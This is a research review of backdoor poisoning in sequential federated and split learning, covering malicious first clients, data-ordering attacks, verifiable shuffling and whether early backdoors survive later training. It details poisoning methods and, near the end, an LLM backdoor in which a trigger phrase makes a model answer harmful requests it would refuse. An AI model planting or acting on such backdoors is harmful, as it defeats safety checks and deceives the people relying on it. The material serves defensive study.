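# Malicious Participants Who Train First: Order Attacks on Sequential Collaborative Training and the Search for a Clean Starting Model

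## How sequential training works and why the first turn matters

Collaborative training lets several organisations build one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Hospitals are the usual example, because each may have too few scans of a disease to train a good model alone, and privacy law often stops them from sharing patient records. The shared model is therefore sent to each participant, called a client, which trains it on private data that stay with the client.

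In sequential training, the first client trains a fresh model on its own data and passes the result to the second, which trains it further and passes it on in turn. Each client therefore starts from a model that carries the effects of all earlier training, including anything a malicious client hid in it. Researchers have built defences that compare each new version of the model with other recent versions and discard those that look tampered with. But if an attacker controls the first client or the first few (a malicious-first order), the early comparisons have no honestly trained version to rely on.

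### Taking turns instead of averaging

The better-known way to train together is parallel federated learning, in which a server sends the same model to all clients, each client trains its own copy, and the server combines the copies, usually by averaging them. *Sharp Bounds for Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2024) compares this with sequential training, which differs in where each client starts and how the next shared model is formed. With M clients, let x_m be the model client m has when it finishes training. In the parallel version, all clients start from the same model, and the next shared model is the average, (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_M)/M. In the sequential version, client m starts from x_(m−1), and the next shared model is x_M, so no averaging step dilutes one participant's contribution with everyone else's.

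Taking turns is slow because only one client works at a time, but it has an advantage when the clients' data differ a lot. In *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, Li and Lyu (2023) proved better convergence guarantees (bounds on how quickly training approaches a good solution) for sequential than for parallel training on such data. Sequential training also did better in their experiments on extremely uneven data.

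*Institutionally Distributed Deep Learning Networks* (Chang, Balachandar and colleagues, 2017) tested sequential training on retinal photographs split among four simulated institutions with 1,500 patients each. Models trained at a single institution averaged 56.3% accuracy at telling diseased from healthy eyes. Passing one model through all four institutions once gave 68.1%. Circulating the model repeatedly, and handing it over after each pass through an institution's data, gave 77.3%, close to the 78.7% achieved with pooled data. This method is called cyclical weight transfer, the weights being the adjustable numbers inside the model.

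More recently, Souza, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center distributed learning approach for Parkinson's disease classification*, trained a travelling model on brain scans from 83 real medical centres. They simulated the network on one computer, which fetched one centre's data at a time. After enough cycles, the model scored 83% on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates patients from healthy people, compared with 80% for central training. Visiting the centres in a new random order each cycle worked better than keeping one fixed order. They write that either a central server or the first centre creates the initial model. In *HarmonyTM*, a later study that builds on the same kind of travelling model, the first centre creates it.

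### One client's turn in split learning

Split learning also passes a model from client to client, but it divides the network between client and server, so a client with weak hardware needs to run only a few layers. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) introduced the method. In its simplest form, the client runs the first layers and the server runs the rest, so the client has to send the server its labels (the correct answers for its training examples), which for a hospital may be patients' diagnoses. For sensitive labels, *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) recommends a U-shaped arrangement, which Gupta and Raskar had also sketched, where the client also runs the last layers and keeps its labels.

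A U-shaped network has three parts. The head is the first few layers and the tail is the last few, and both sit with the client. The backbone is everything between them, and it sits on the server. The division is very lopsided. For ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSplit*, list 9,536 parameters in the head, 5,130 in the tail and about 11.2 million in the backbone. A client's turn goes like this:

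1. The client runs a batch of its data through the head and sends the output to the server.
2. The server runs that output through the backbone and sends the result back.
3. The client runs the result through the tail, which gives a prediction. It compares the prediction with the true label and computes the loss, a number for how wrong the prediction was.
4. The correction then travels backwards. The client works out how the tail should change and sends the server the gradients, which tell the server how to adjust the backbone. The server returns gradients for the head.
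5. When the client has finished with its data, it passes the head and tail to the next client. The backbone stays on the server, and the next client starts from all three parts as they now stand.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model after one client's turn. That client's update is the difference between the model after the turn and the model before it.

Steps 3 and 4 give a dishonest client a lot of influence over training. The server has neither the data nor the labels, so it cannot tell whether the client computed the loss honestly. It has to trust the gradients it uses to adjust eleven million parameters.

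The first client also has a special role in Gupta and Raskar's original algorithm, because it sets the starting weights of the client-side layers. It chooses them at random, and the server does the same for its own layers. Later clients fetch the client-side weights of whoever trained last, either directly or through a server. Gupta and Raskar prove by induction that this produces the same network as ordinary training on one machine. In the base case, the first client has the correct weights because it created them. In the inductive step, a client that has the correct weights at the start of one step also has them at the start of the next. In their tests, the algorithm reached 92.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 92.45% for training on a single machine. But the proof assumes that clients follow the procedure. If the first client is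 an attacker, the base case fails, and the hand-over rule still passes that client's weights to everyone after it.

### What the attacker wants and controls

The attacker tries to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model should behave normally on all other inputs so that nobody notices the attack. In one of Rieger and colleagues' tests, the trigger was a striped background, and the poisoned model was meant to label cars in front of it as birds. In other tests, the trigger was a small coloured rectangle.

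Two percentages describe how well such an attack works. Backdoor accuracy (BA) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label. Main task accuracy (MA) is ordinary accuracy on clean inputs. The attacker wants high BA and the defender wants low BA, but both want MA to stay the same. Even a model that was never attacked can have a BA above zero, because some of its ordinary mistakes happen to match the attacker's label. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) reports a BA of 3.71% on CIFAR-10 with no attack.

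A small number of attackers can plant a backdoor. When two of ten clients were malicious and there was no defence, Sheybani and colleagues measured a backdoor accuracy of 93.29%, while main-task accuracy fell only from 74.63% to 70.56%. With the same proportion of attackers, Rieger and colleagues measured a backdoor accuracy of 59.3% for the striped background and 100% for the rectangle.

The two teams assume nearly the same attacker. It fully controls some clients, including their data, labels, heads and tails, and the loss they compute, but it does not control the server. In *SafeSplit* it also knows which defence it faces. The argument for trusting the server is that its operator is identifiable and would suffer reputational damage if an attack came to light, whereas clients may be anonymous phones. This is reasonable for a cloud company but less obviously so for a consortium in which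 one member runs the server. Rieger and colleagues allow the attacker at most N/2 − 1 of N clients, or four out of ten, while Sheybani and colleagues design their detection without assuming any particular share.

### Why defences from parallel training do not carry over

Backdoor defences for parallel federated learning have existed for years, and many rely on all clients starting each round from the same model. Krum, for example, measures the distance between every pair of updates and picks the update closest to its neighbours. An attacker's update tends to be far from the others, at least when the attacker is careless.

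In sequential training, each client starts from a different model, so two updates can differ even when both clients are honest. Rieger and colleagues point out that even two clients with identical data may produce different updates if their starting models differ. An update's distance from the others is therefore a much less reliable sign of tampering.

A malicious client's influence is harder to remove in sequential training than in parallel training. A server in parallel training can wait for all the updates, drop the suspicious ones and average the rest. But suppose ten clients train in sequence and the server discovers at the end of the round that the third was malicious. Clients four to ten all built on the third client's model, so their work is suspect too, and the server has to discard eight turns to remove one. Repeating the round doesn't solve this, because an attacker can behave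 well the first time and poison the repeat. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak et al., 2025) lists this as a general weakness of the method, which lacks robust ways to verify the integrity of training and lets colluding clients exploit the sequence.

Some experiments back this up. Rieger and colleagues adapted Krum and a frequency-based defence to split learning and also tried differential privacy, which here means limiting (clipping) the size of updates and adding random noise. None of the three stopped the backdoor. Sheybani and colleagues found that noise and clipping lowered BA only from 80.41% to 50.38%. Clustering the updates lowered BA to 4.66%, but it also lowered MA from 70.95% to 52.06% and passed over the newest honest model 88% of the time. Both teams were comparing these methods with their own defences, so they had little reason to tune the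 competing methods hard. Still, the clustering result is what one would expect if honest updates already differ from one another, because a filter strict enough to catch the attacker also rejects many good updates.

### Three ways to come first

Defences for split learning get around part of this problem by looking for updates that contradict what the model has already learned. If honest clients have trained the model to recognise cars, a backdoor has to overwrite that behaviour for some inputs, which should produce a large and unusual change. This is a reasonable way to catch an attacker in the middle of the queue, but it assumes that an honest client has already trained. A malicious first client trains its backdoor into a network that has learned nothing, so there is no earlier behaviour to contradict. The honest client who trains next, and whose data work against the backdoor, could even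 be the one whose update looks strange. Sheybani and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs at least one benign model to begin with, especially when the first clients in the queue are all malicious.

How likely that is depends on how the attacker comes to be first.

Even when most clients are honest, malicious clients can go first by chance and can outnumber honest ones among the first few. If a server shuffles ten clients, two of them malicious, a malicious client goes first in 20% of shuffles, and the two take the first two places in 1 of 45. With four malicious clients, the most that *SafeSplit* allows among ten, one of them goes first in 40% of shuffles, and they fill the first three places in 1 of 30.

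An attacker may also be able to influence its place in the training order. The published algorithm for *SafeSplit* works through a fixed list of clients, so a client's place depends on who wrote the list and whether the client could influence it. Gupta and Raskar's server waits for the next client to send data, which would seem to favour clients that connect early. The newer *Tram-FL* (Maejima, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) circulates one model among organisations such as hospitals or banks, with no central server, and computes the order from what they report about themselves. Participants share in advance how many examples of each label they hold. The scheme uses those counts to decide how much training each one does, and those with more to do go earlier. A participant could plausibly get an earlier turn by lying about its counts, though this is an inference from the rules and not a demonstrated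 attack.

Finally, the attacker may control the scheduler, the party that decides the order. In ordinary split learning, this would normally mean corrupting the server, which the usual attacker model rules out. *Tram-FL* has no server, so the participant that starts each cycle computes the route for everyone, and the last participant of one cycle starts the next. The first holder of the model is random, so a malicious client could become the scheduler by chance and put its accomplices next. The other participants have the same label counts and could recompute the route to check it, but the published algorithm includes no such step.

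## Who sets the order: the 2021 data-ordering attack and the protection random order gives

An attacker who controls only the training order can slow a model's learning or wreck it, even when all the data are clean. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed this in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) for ordinary training on one machine, where the attacker orders data examples instead of clients. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method. It takes many small steps, each based on a small random group of examples called a batch.

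The simplest remedy is a random order that the attacker cannot influence. It works well for data, but for clients it works less well.

### Why order matters

At each step, training computes the gradient of the loss on one batch (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the model's parameters a little way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, controls how far. The order of the batches matters because training computes the second batch's gradient after the first step has already moved the parameters. If training computed every gradient at the same starting point, the moves would add up to the same total in any order.

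Write θ_1 for the starting parameters and g_1 and g_2 for the two batches' gradients at that point. The first step moves the parameters by −ηg_1. This changes the second batch's gradient by about −ηH_2g_1, where H_2 is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how that gradient varies as the parameters move. After both steps,

θ_3 ≈ θ_1 − η(g_1 + g_2) + η²H_2g_1

With the batches swapped, the last term becomes η²H_1g_2 and the rest stays the same. For N batches, Shumailov and colleagues give the general form:

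θ_(N+1) = θ_1 − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_(k<j) H_j g_k + terms of order N³η³

The double sum pairs each batch j with every batch k that came before it, so it depends on the order.

A model with one parameter shows how the order of examples affects training. Suppose the parameter starts at 0, two examples have targets of +1 and −1, and each loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the +1 example moves the parameter to 0.1. The step on the −1 example is then slightly larger, because the parameter is farther from that target, and the parameter ends at −0.01. In the opposite order it ends at +0.01. With a learning rate of 0.5, the two end points are −0.25 and +0.25, so a fivefold increase in the learning rate makes the gap between them 25 times as large.

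An attacker wants an order in which these second-order terms push against the direction that would improve the model. Calculating them directly takes a lot of compute, so the 2021 attack ranks examples by their loss instead, on the reasoning that examples the model gets badly wrong usually have large gradients.

### The 2021 attacks

The attacker sits between the stored data and the training program, for instance in the operating system or in the software that draws random samples. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker cannot see the model being trained. It spends the first epoch (one full pass through the data) watching, and trains a small model of its own on the same examples. After that, it ranks the examples by their loss on its own model and supplies them from low to high, from high to low, or alternating between the two ends of the ranking.

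The attacker can reorder whole batches without changing their contents, reshuffle individual examples into new batches, or replace a batch's contents by repeating some examples and leaving others out. These are the test accuracies under the first two attacks, across the four ranking policies, with 32 examples per batch:

| Dataset and model | No attack | Batches reordered | Examples reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
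| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes), ResNet-18 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes), ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News (news articles), small text classifier | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The reshuffling results for image models understate the attack's damage because they come from the best epoch, which was the first, when the attacker was still only observing. In almost all later epochs, these models did no better than guessing.

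Reshuffling examples between batches does more damage than reordering whole batches, because ordinary batches each average over 32 random examples and so resemble one another. Rearranging them gains the attacker little, whereas batches built from examples sorted by loss differ a great deal. This fits the paper's theory, in which the attack gets stronger as the gradients vary more relative to their mean.

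In one experiment on ResNet-18, the attacker chose the data order in epoch 10 and left it random in every other epoch. The damage lasted more than 90 epochs. Ordering the batches in epoch 10 from low to high loss left accuracy 3% lower at epoch 100. The most harmful arrangement filled each batch with examples of a single class.

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors with clean data. The attacker calculates the gradient a poisoned batch would produce, then searches for genuine, correctly labelled examples whose combined gradient is similar. They tried this on VGG16, another image network, after ten epochs of normal training on CIFAR-10. With a flag-like trigger covering 30% of the image and batches of 32, backdoor accuracy averaged 91% for an attacker who could see the model and 56% for one who couldn't. Ordinary poisoning reached 99.7%, and an unattacked model scored 10.9%. A trigger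 of nine white lines, which also affected 30% of the image, reached only 34% and 18%. The attacker chooses which examples the model sees as well as their order, so "order alone" describes this attack only loosely.

The 2021 paper was first for ordinary step-by-step training, but *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that malicious scheduling could ruin a model in asynchronous training, where several program threads update one model without waiting for each other. The attacker, who controls the operating system, pauses a thread that is about to make a large early update and releases it late in training, when updates should be small. On ResNet-18, this could return a fully trained model to its accuracy before training, or make it predict a chosen label up to about 40% of the time instead of 10%.

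### What later work confirmed and limited

The 2021 paper's appendix shows a limit of reordering batches. When the training program drew new batches every epoch, reordering them lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models of the same kind by at most 1.1 percentage points, compared with 11 to 12 when the batches stayed fixed. Reshuffling examples still lowered accuracy by at least 55 points. Fresh random batches therefore protect against an attacker who can only reorder them, but not against one who chooses which examples go into them.

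*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much weaker ordering attack. Of these experiments, it is the closest to a malicious-first order, because the attacker chooses only which examples come first. The attack targets the ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and can get stuck there and stop learning. It uses examples that push a layer's weights downwards. Placing 100 of them ahead of the rest of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93% to 95.04%. Each condition had only one run, and starting with 20 chosen examples did more lasting damage than starting with 50, so some of this small effect may be noise.

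The same team then added 200 poisoned examples to the training set and let the victim shuffle everything, which removed the attacker's control of the order but not the poisoned examples. In most conditions, accuracy still fell to about 86–88%.

In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) found that order decided whether a model learned arithmetic modulo 9,973 from a training set covering 0.3% of the possible inputs. With either of two fixed orders, repeated every epoch, the model reached 99.5% test accuracy within 659 epochs. One of these orders was a random shuffle drawn once and reused. With a new random order each epoch, the model reached only 0.30% after 5,000 epochs on the same examples, and an order designed to hinder learning prevented it entirely. LeDoux estimates that order-dependent effects made up about 85% of the cumulative gradient size in every condition, including random shuffling.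 In this account, shuffling makes the effects point in different directions, so they cancel over many steps.

This task is artificial, so it would be rash to expect such a gap in medical imaging. The point about cancellation matters more for client order, because cancellation requires many steps.

### From the order of data to the order of clients

The same mechanism applies to client order, because a client's turn is a long series of steps and every later client computes its gradients from where those steps ended. The formula above assumes small moves, but a whole turn is a larger move, so the formula explains why client order matters without predicting how much.

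A malicious scheduler may be able to do more damage by ordering clients than by ordering batches, because random batches resemble one another, whereas two hospitals can have very different patients. If each client's data come mostly from one class, sequential training closely resembles the single-class batches that did the most damage in the 2021 experiment. This is an inference, since Shumailov and colleagues ordered examples and batches, never clients.

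The evidence on whether order matters among honest clients is mixed. *Decentralized Personalization for Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Gossip Contrastive Mutual Learning* (2025) describes a system in which medical sites pass models to one another. Ten random sequences of senders and receivers produced almost the same final quality, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a score for how well predicted outlines match the true ones. But that system trains each site to adapt to incoming models, which probably reduces the effect of order. In plain split learning, *Vulnerability Due to Training Order in Split Learning* (2021) found that a hospital's results depended heavily on whether it trained first or last. This is a forgetting problem, which the next section covers.

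The 2021 attacker set the order of the training data and had only clean data, though a few well-chosen batches could be enough to do damage. A malicious client instead brings its own poisoned data and needs only an early turn, which it might get by luck. The 2021 attacker also let the model train normally for one epoch before interfering, and for ten epochs before planting a backdoor, so those experiments give no direct evidence about a model whose first training is malicious.

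Random order stops the 2021 attack because controlling the order is the attacker's only means of attack. It gives less protection in sequential collaborative training, where a malicious client that can't choose its place can still poison the model and may be placed first by chance.

### How much a random order helps

Suppose m of N clients are malicious and every order is equally likely. The chance that the first k clients are all malicious is

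m/N × (m−1)/(N−1) × … × (m−k+1)/(N−k+1)

This gives the earlier odds for ten clients. With two attackers, the chance that they take the first two places is 2/10 × 1/9, or 1 in 45. With four attackers, the chance that they fill the first three places is 4/10 × 3/9 × 2/8, or 1 in 30. The first three places matter for ZORRO because it keeps three earlier checkpoints for comparison.

A defence might also fail when attackers hold most of the early places but not all. As the last column shows, this is far more likely than attackers holding every early place.

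| Clients | First is malicious | First two are malicious | First three are malicious | At least two of first three are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 malicious of 10 | 20% | 2.2% | 0% | 6.7% |
| 4 malicious of 10 | 40% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 33.3% |
| 12 malicious of 20 | 60% | 34.7% | 19.3% | 65.6% |

The bottom row adds ten fake clients, registered by the two attackers, to the top row. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The shuffle still gives every client an equal chance at each position, but the attackers now control most of the clients. A random order therefore needs some control over who may join, which is easier for a consortium of known hospitals than for an app that anyone can install.

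Luck also doesn't even out when shuffling clients as it does when shuffling data. A program that shuffles 60,000 examples every epoch makes so many small random draws that a bad one hardly matters. The first client is chosen only once per training run, and reshuffling the clients in later cycles does not change who went first.

Li, Lyu and Liu (2025), in *A Unified Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Data Permutations*, quantify the benefit of having many items to shuffle. They bound how far the running total of gradients can drift from what an average sequence would give. The bound grows in proportion to N, the number of items, for the worst order, but roughly with √N for random orders. They extend the approach to the order of honest clients in a partly parallel form of federated learning. However, the random-order bound includes a constant to allow for unlucky orders.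 With a 5% allowance, it is tighter than the worst-case bound only above about a hundred items. For ten clients it gives no extra guarantee, although a typical random order would still do better than the worst one.

The attacker can also wait for a favourable order. A client that receives an untrained model may well realise that it is first, so it can attack in that run and behave honestly in the others. If a consortium trains 30 separate models with four attackers among its ten clients, the chance that attackers fill the first three places in at least one run is 64%. Waiting is even easier if a run restarts with a new shuffle whenever a client drops out, because malicious clients can keep dropping out until they get an order that suits them.

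### Who can be trusted to shuffle

*SafeSplit* and *ZORRO* assume an honest server, so the server could shuffle the clients itself, but it would still need a good source of randomness. Computers usually generate random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who learns the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveyed the main machine-learning libraries and found some weak choices. Keras, for example, uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default. TensorFlow Federated takes the seed for its privacy noise from the system clock, so an attacker who knows the start time to within ten seconds needs to try only about ten million possibilities. The paper's tool, RNGGuard, finds insecure random functions in a library's code and replaces them while the program runs.

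Their work concerns randomness inside training, but a predictable client shuffle would be just as useful to an attacker. The attacker could work out which places in the registration list the shuffle will put first, and try to register in them.

Without a trusted server, the clients need a shuffle they can check. One way would be to publish the final client list, wait for an unpredictable public random number, and feed both into a known shuffling algorithm. Anyone could then recompute the order. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) points to an existing service from the US standards agency NIST that publishes 512 random bits every minute. Users can combine these with bits from other sources, so that the result is random as long as one source is.

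The list of clients has to be final before the random number appears. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes a scheme for data that derives the seed from the dataset, so changing a single bit produces a completely different order and it is hard to work backwards from a desired one. For clients, though, deriving the seed from the list of their cryptographic keys would let an attacker keep generating new keys until it got the order it wanted. At odds of 1 in 45, that would take about 45 attempts, which a computer can make in an instant. *zkUnlearner* (2025) avoids this problem for batches by using public randomness that the trainer does not control.

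Clients could also make the random number together, with each committing to a secret value and revealing it later. The known weakness is that whoever reveals last can see the result in advance and may refuse to reveal if a different result would be better for them. *Pseudo-MDPs* (2025), which studies this attack on the Ethereum blockchain, notes that whoever controls the last k contributions can choose among 2^k seeds. If four of ten clients are attackers and all four reveal last, they can choose among 16 shuffles, and their chance of filling the first three places rises from 3.3% to 42%. Expelling any client that fails to reveal would make refusing much less attractive.

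The most developed protocol in this area is Jiang, Ye and colleagues' *Lotto* (2024), which protects the choice of participants in parallel federated learning from a malicious server. Each client uses a verifiable random function, a cryptographic tool that turns the client's secret key and the round number into a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct. A client may take part if its number falls below a threshold, and the other participants check the proofs. A separate key authority generates the keys, so a client can't keep making new ones until it gets a low enough number.

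*Lotto* limits the expected share of dishonest participants to at most about 1.3 times their share of the population, and lengthens each round by less than 10%. It makes no assumption about the size of their population share, so an attacker still benefits from any fake clients that can register.

Two 2022 papers propose simpler designs. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* has the clients run the same kind of function on a random value from a blockchain. *Dordis* suggests that the server run it on a digest of the current model and send the proof to the chosen clients. The argument is that nobody can easily steer a trained model towards a convenient digest. This argument is weakest in the first round, when the model is still a set of random numbers and a dishonest server could redraw them until the function gave a favourable result.

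All three protocols determine who takes part, but not who goes first. *Lotto* could probably do both if clients trained in ascending order of their random numbers and everyone could check the ranking. But the server would still relay the messages, and it could falsely report that honest clients at the top of the list had gone offline. With two attackers among ten clients, a malicious client is first or second in 38% of orders, so one false dropout report could raise the chance that a malicious client goes first from 20% to 38%.

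## Does what the first client taught survive? Experiments on forgetting and early poisoning

An attacker may gain nothing by training first. Every later client retrains the same parameters, so the honest clients may overwrite the attacker's changes. If they do, the first turn is the worst one for an attacker, who would have no reason to manipulate the shuffle to get it.

When a neural network trains on one set of data and then on another, its performance on the first set often falls sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This could undo an early attack, but only if the backdoor fades the way ordinary learning does.

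### What going first cost five X-ray collections

*Vulnerability Due to Training Order in Split Learning* measured forgetting in split learning with no attacker present. Five clients trained a network to spot suspected tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Clients A, B and C had images from private hospitals, and D and E had public collections, with 8,708 training images in all. Each client also had 500 test images, about a tenth of which showed suspected tuberculosis. The network was DenseNet-121, a common image classifier, in the U-shaped arrangement, and each run lasted ten cycles.

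For each client, the researchers trained the model once with that client first in every cycle and once with it last, then tested both versions on that client's own images. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the radiologists' labels (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement).

| Client | Training images | Kappa when first | Kappa when last | Drop | Kappa in parallel variant |
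|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,816 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 63% | 0.22 |
| B | 3,772 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 78% | 0.58 |
| C | 1,150 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.55 |
| D | 880 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 17% | 0.62 |
| E | 1,090 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 10% | 0.72 |

All five clients did worse when they went first. Across kappa and two other measures, the paper puts the average drop at 31%. Having more data did not protect a client: B had the most images by far and lost the most. (The paper's text assigns the 78% drop to A, but its table shows it for B.)

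The researchers then followed client A as they added the other clients one at a time. With two, three, four and five clients in the cycle, A's kappa was 20%, 33%, 36% and 63% lower when it trained first than when it trained last. They conclude that forgetting gets worse with more clients in between. The trend is less regular in absolute terms, with gaps of 0.09, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.19, because A's kappa when it trained last also tended to fall as clients joined. The drop in F1 score, another accuracy measure, was 23% with three clients, 21% with four and 37% with five. The paper gives no error margins, so the safest reading is that forgetting was clearly worse with five clients than with two.

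The last column of the table shows results for SplitFedv3, a parallel variant in which all clients train at the same time. Each client keeps its own head and tail, and the server averages the resulting backbones at the end of each cycle, so order makes no difference. For four of the five clients, the parallel score lies between the two sequential ones, so averaging removed both the advantage of going last and the disadvantage of going first. Averaging would presumably dilute an attacker's contribution too, though the study didn't test that.

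"First" in this study means first in every cycle. Client A trained ten times in either position. Its score was lower when it went first because four other clients always trained after it, not because it had started from an untrained network. The experiment therefore measures how much a client's score drops when it trains far from the end. This is still relevant to a malicious first client, whose first turn is as far from the end of training as possible.

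Tirana, Tsigkari and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning*, repeating each experiment at least ten times. They used a hybrid method that averages the client-side layers but trains the server's layers on one client after another. Ten clients shared CIFAR-10, and 80% of each client's images came from a single class. The classes held by the last clients in the sequence consistently did best. Overall accuracy after 100 rounds was 43%, compared with 80% when the classes were evenly mixed. Forgetting due to order mattered most when the server trained most of the layers, as it does in the ResNet-18 split that *SafeSplit* uses.

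*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one method that aims to reduce this forgetting by revisiting earlier knowledge during training and slowing the model's updates. Slower updates would help the model keep what it learned from an early hospital, but they could also help it keep an early backdoor.

### Why a backdoor can outlast ordinary learning

When hospital B trains after hospital A, it uses the same kind of X-rays with the same two labels. Its training changes the features the model relied on for A's patients, and wherever the two hospitals' images differ, the model shifts to fit B's.

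A backdoor is different because honest data rarely contain the trigger. Suppose a malicious client has taught the model to label cars in front of a striped wall as birds. If the next client has no such pictures, its loss doesn't depend on how the model labels them, so its training doesn't directly correct the mistake. The backdoor can still fade, but only as a side effect of training on the client's other images.

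In 2021, Sun, Li and colleagues, in *FL-WBC*, gave a mathematical account of this for parallel federated learning. They define the attack's effect, δ, as the difference between the model that training would have produced without the attack and the model it actually produced. They then estimate how honest training changes δ. With only one client training at a time, as in sequential training, their averaging drops out and each training step gives

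δ_new ≈ δ − ηHδ

As in the data-ordering formula, η is the learning rate and H is a matrix of second derivatives, here of the honest client's loss. If Hδ is zero, the honest client computes the same gradient with or without the attack, so its training does not change δ.

The size of Hδ strongly affects how much of the attack's effect remains after many steps. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and H multiplies δ by a single number, the curvature. If the curvature is 1, each step removes 1% of the effect and about 0.004% remains after 1,000 steps, whereas about 99% remains if the curvature is 0.001.

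In experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, Sun and colleagues found that Hδ was indeed close to zero when attacks were effective, and that attacks were harder to remove when clients had very different data. They attribute this difficulty to clients with only a few classes training only part of the network, which leaves more room for the attack. The same could happen in sequential training among hospitals with very different patients.

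The formula is less reliable when the malicious client trains first, because it assumes that δ is small and the first turn changes an untrained network a lot. Directions that have little effect on the honest loss at the start may also matter later, once the network has learned more.

The choice of trigger affects how long a backdoor lasts. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) found that a backdoor for cars in front of striped walls worked better than one for green cars. It suggests that green cars are closer to honest clients' data, so those clients' training is more likely to overwrite the backdoor. In a word-prediction model, backdoors triggered by common sentences also faded sooner.

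*Chameleon* (2023) points out that honest images with the attacker's target label, such as ordinary pictures of birds, can reinforce a backdoor and slow its disappearance. According to the paper, forgetting should still erase any backdoor eventually once the attacker has left.

### How long attacks have lasted

Sun and colleagues also measured how many rounds an attack lasted before wearing off. They simulated 100 devices, ten of which took part in each round. Each round had a 10% chance of being an attack round, in which five of the ten participants were malicious. The attackers wanted the model to misclassify particular images without using a trigger. With one target image, the researchers considered the attack to have worn off when the model's confidence in the wrong label fell below 50%.

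The server used two forms of robust averaging, which limit the influence of extreme updates. With one target image, neither brought the confidence below 50% within ten rounds. With ten target images, the attack wore off after five to nine rounds in all but one of the settings. The paper suggests that changing the answers for ten images takes up more of the network, so honest training is more likely to undo the effect. These are short periods, so the results show that an attack can outlast the attacker's participation, but not that it survives a full training run.

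Their remedy is for honest clients to add random noise where H is close to zero, to disrupt the attack's effect there. With one target image, this removed the effect within one round when clients had similar data and within five rounds when they didn't, with less than a 5% loss of accuracy. In sequential training, the honest clients after an attacker could in principle do the same.

Some newer backdoors last much longer. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients took part only in the first 400 rounds of parallel training. The paper's own backdoor stayed effective for more than 1,000 rounds, while two older kinds gradually faded. The experiment did not include attackers who started later, so it does not show whether starting early helped.

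### Experiments that changed the timing

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* had a single attacker take part in one round of a 10,000-round training run and varied which round that was. The model predicted the next word in a sentence, and the backdoor made it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker enlarged its update about a hundredfold so that its model would replace the shared one after averaging. The experiment is unusually relevant to sequential training, where a client's model replaces the shared one even if the update isn't enlarged.

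Backdoors planted in the very early rounds tended to disappear quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. The paper's explanation is that early training teaches the model patterns that all clients share, such as common words, so the clients' updates point the same way and add up to a large change that overwrites the backdoor. Later updates reflect what is peculiar to each client's data and mostly cancel out when averaged.

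The first half of that explanation also applies to sequential training, where the early turns make large changes too, but the second half applies less well because there is no averaging to cancel out updates. A late backdoor might therefore fade faster in sequential training than it did here.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied when language models saw poisoned examples during training. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through general training, and put the poisoned examples at the beginning of the data, at the end, or throughout. The backdoor made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse whenever a certain phrase followed them.

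Spreading the poisoned examples throughout training worked best. Putting them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100, but putting them at the beginning was mostly ineffective. After enough clean fine-tuning, the success rate of an early backdoor fell almost to zero.

Going last was not an advantage in two cases. With only 20 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked when they came at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but suspect that clean fine-tuning had made the behaviour harder to learn. Poisoning at the end also failed when the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, because by then the steps were too small to teach the model much. A late client in sequential training would face the same problem if the learning rate fell from turn to turn.

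In another experiment, the team added ten batches of poisoned text to the general training of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, starting from copies saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches. The trigger made the model switch from English to German, and the learning rate was the same each time. In all three cases, four poisoned batches were enough for a high success rate, so longer clean training beforehand had not made the model noticeably harder to poison.

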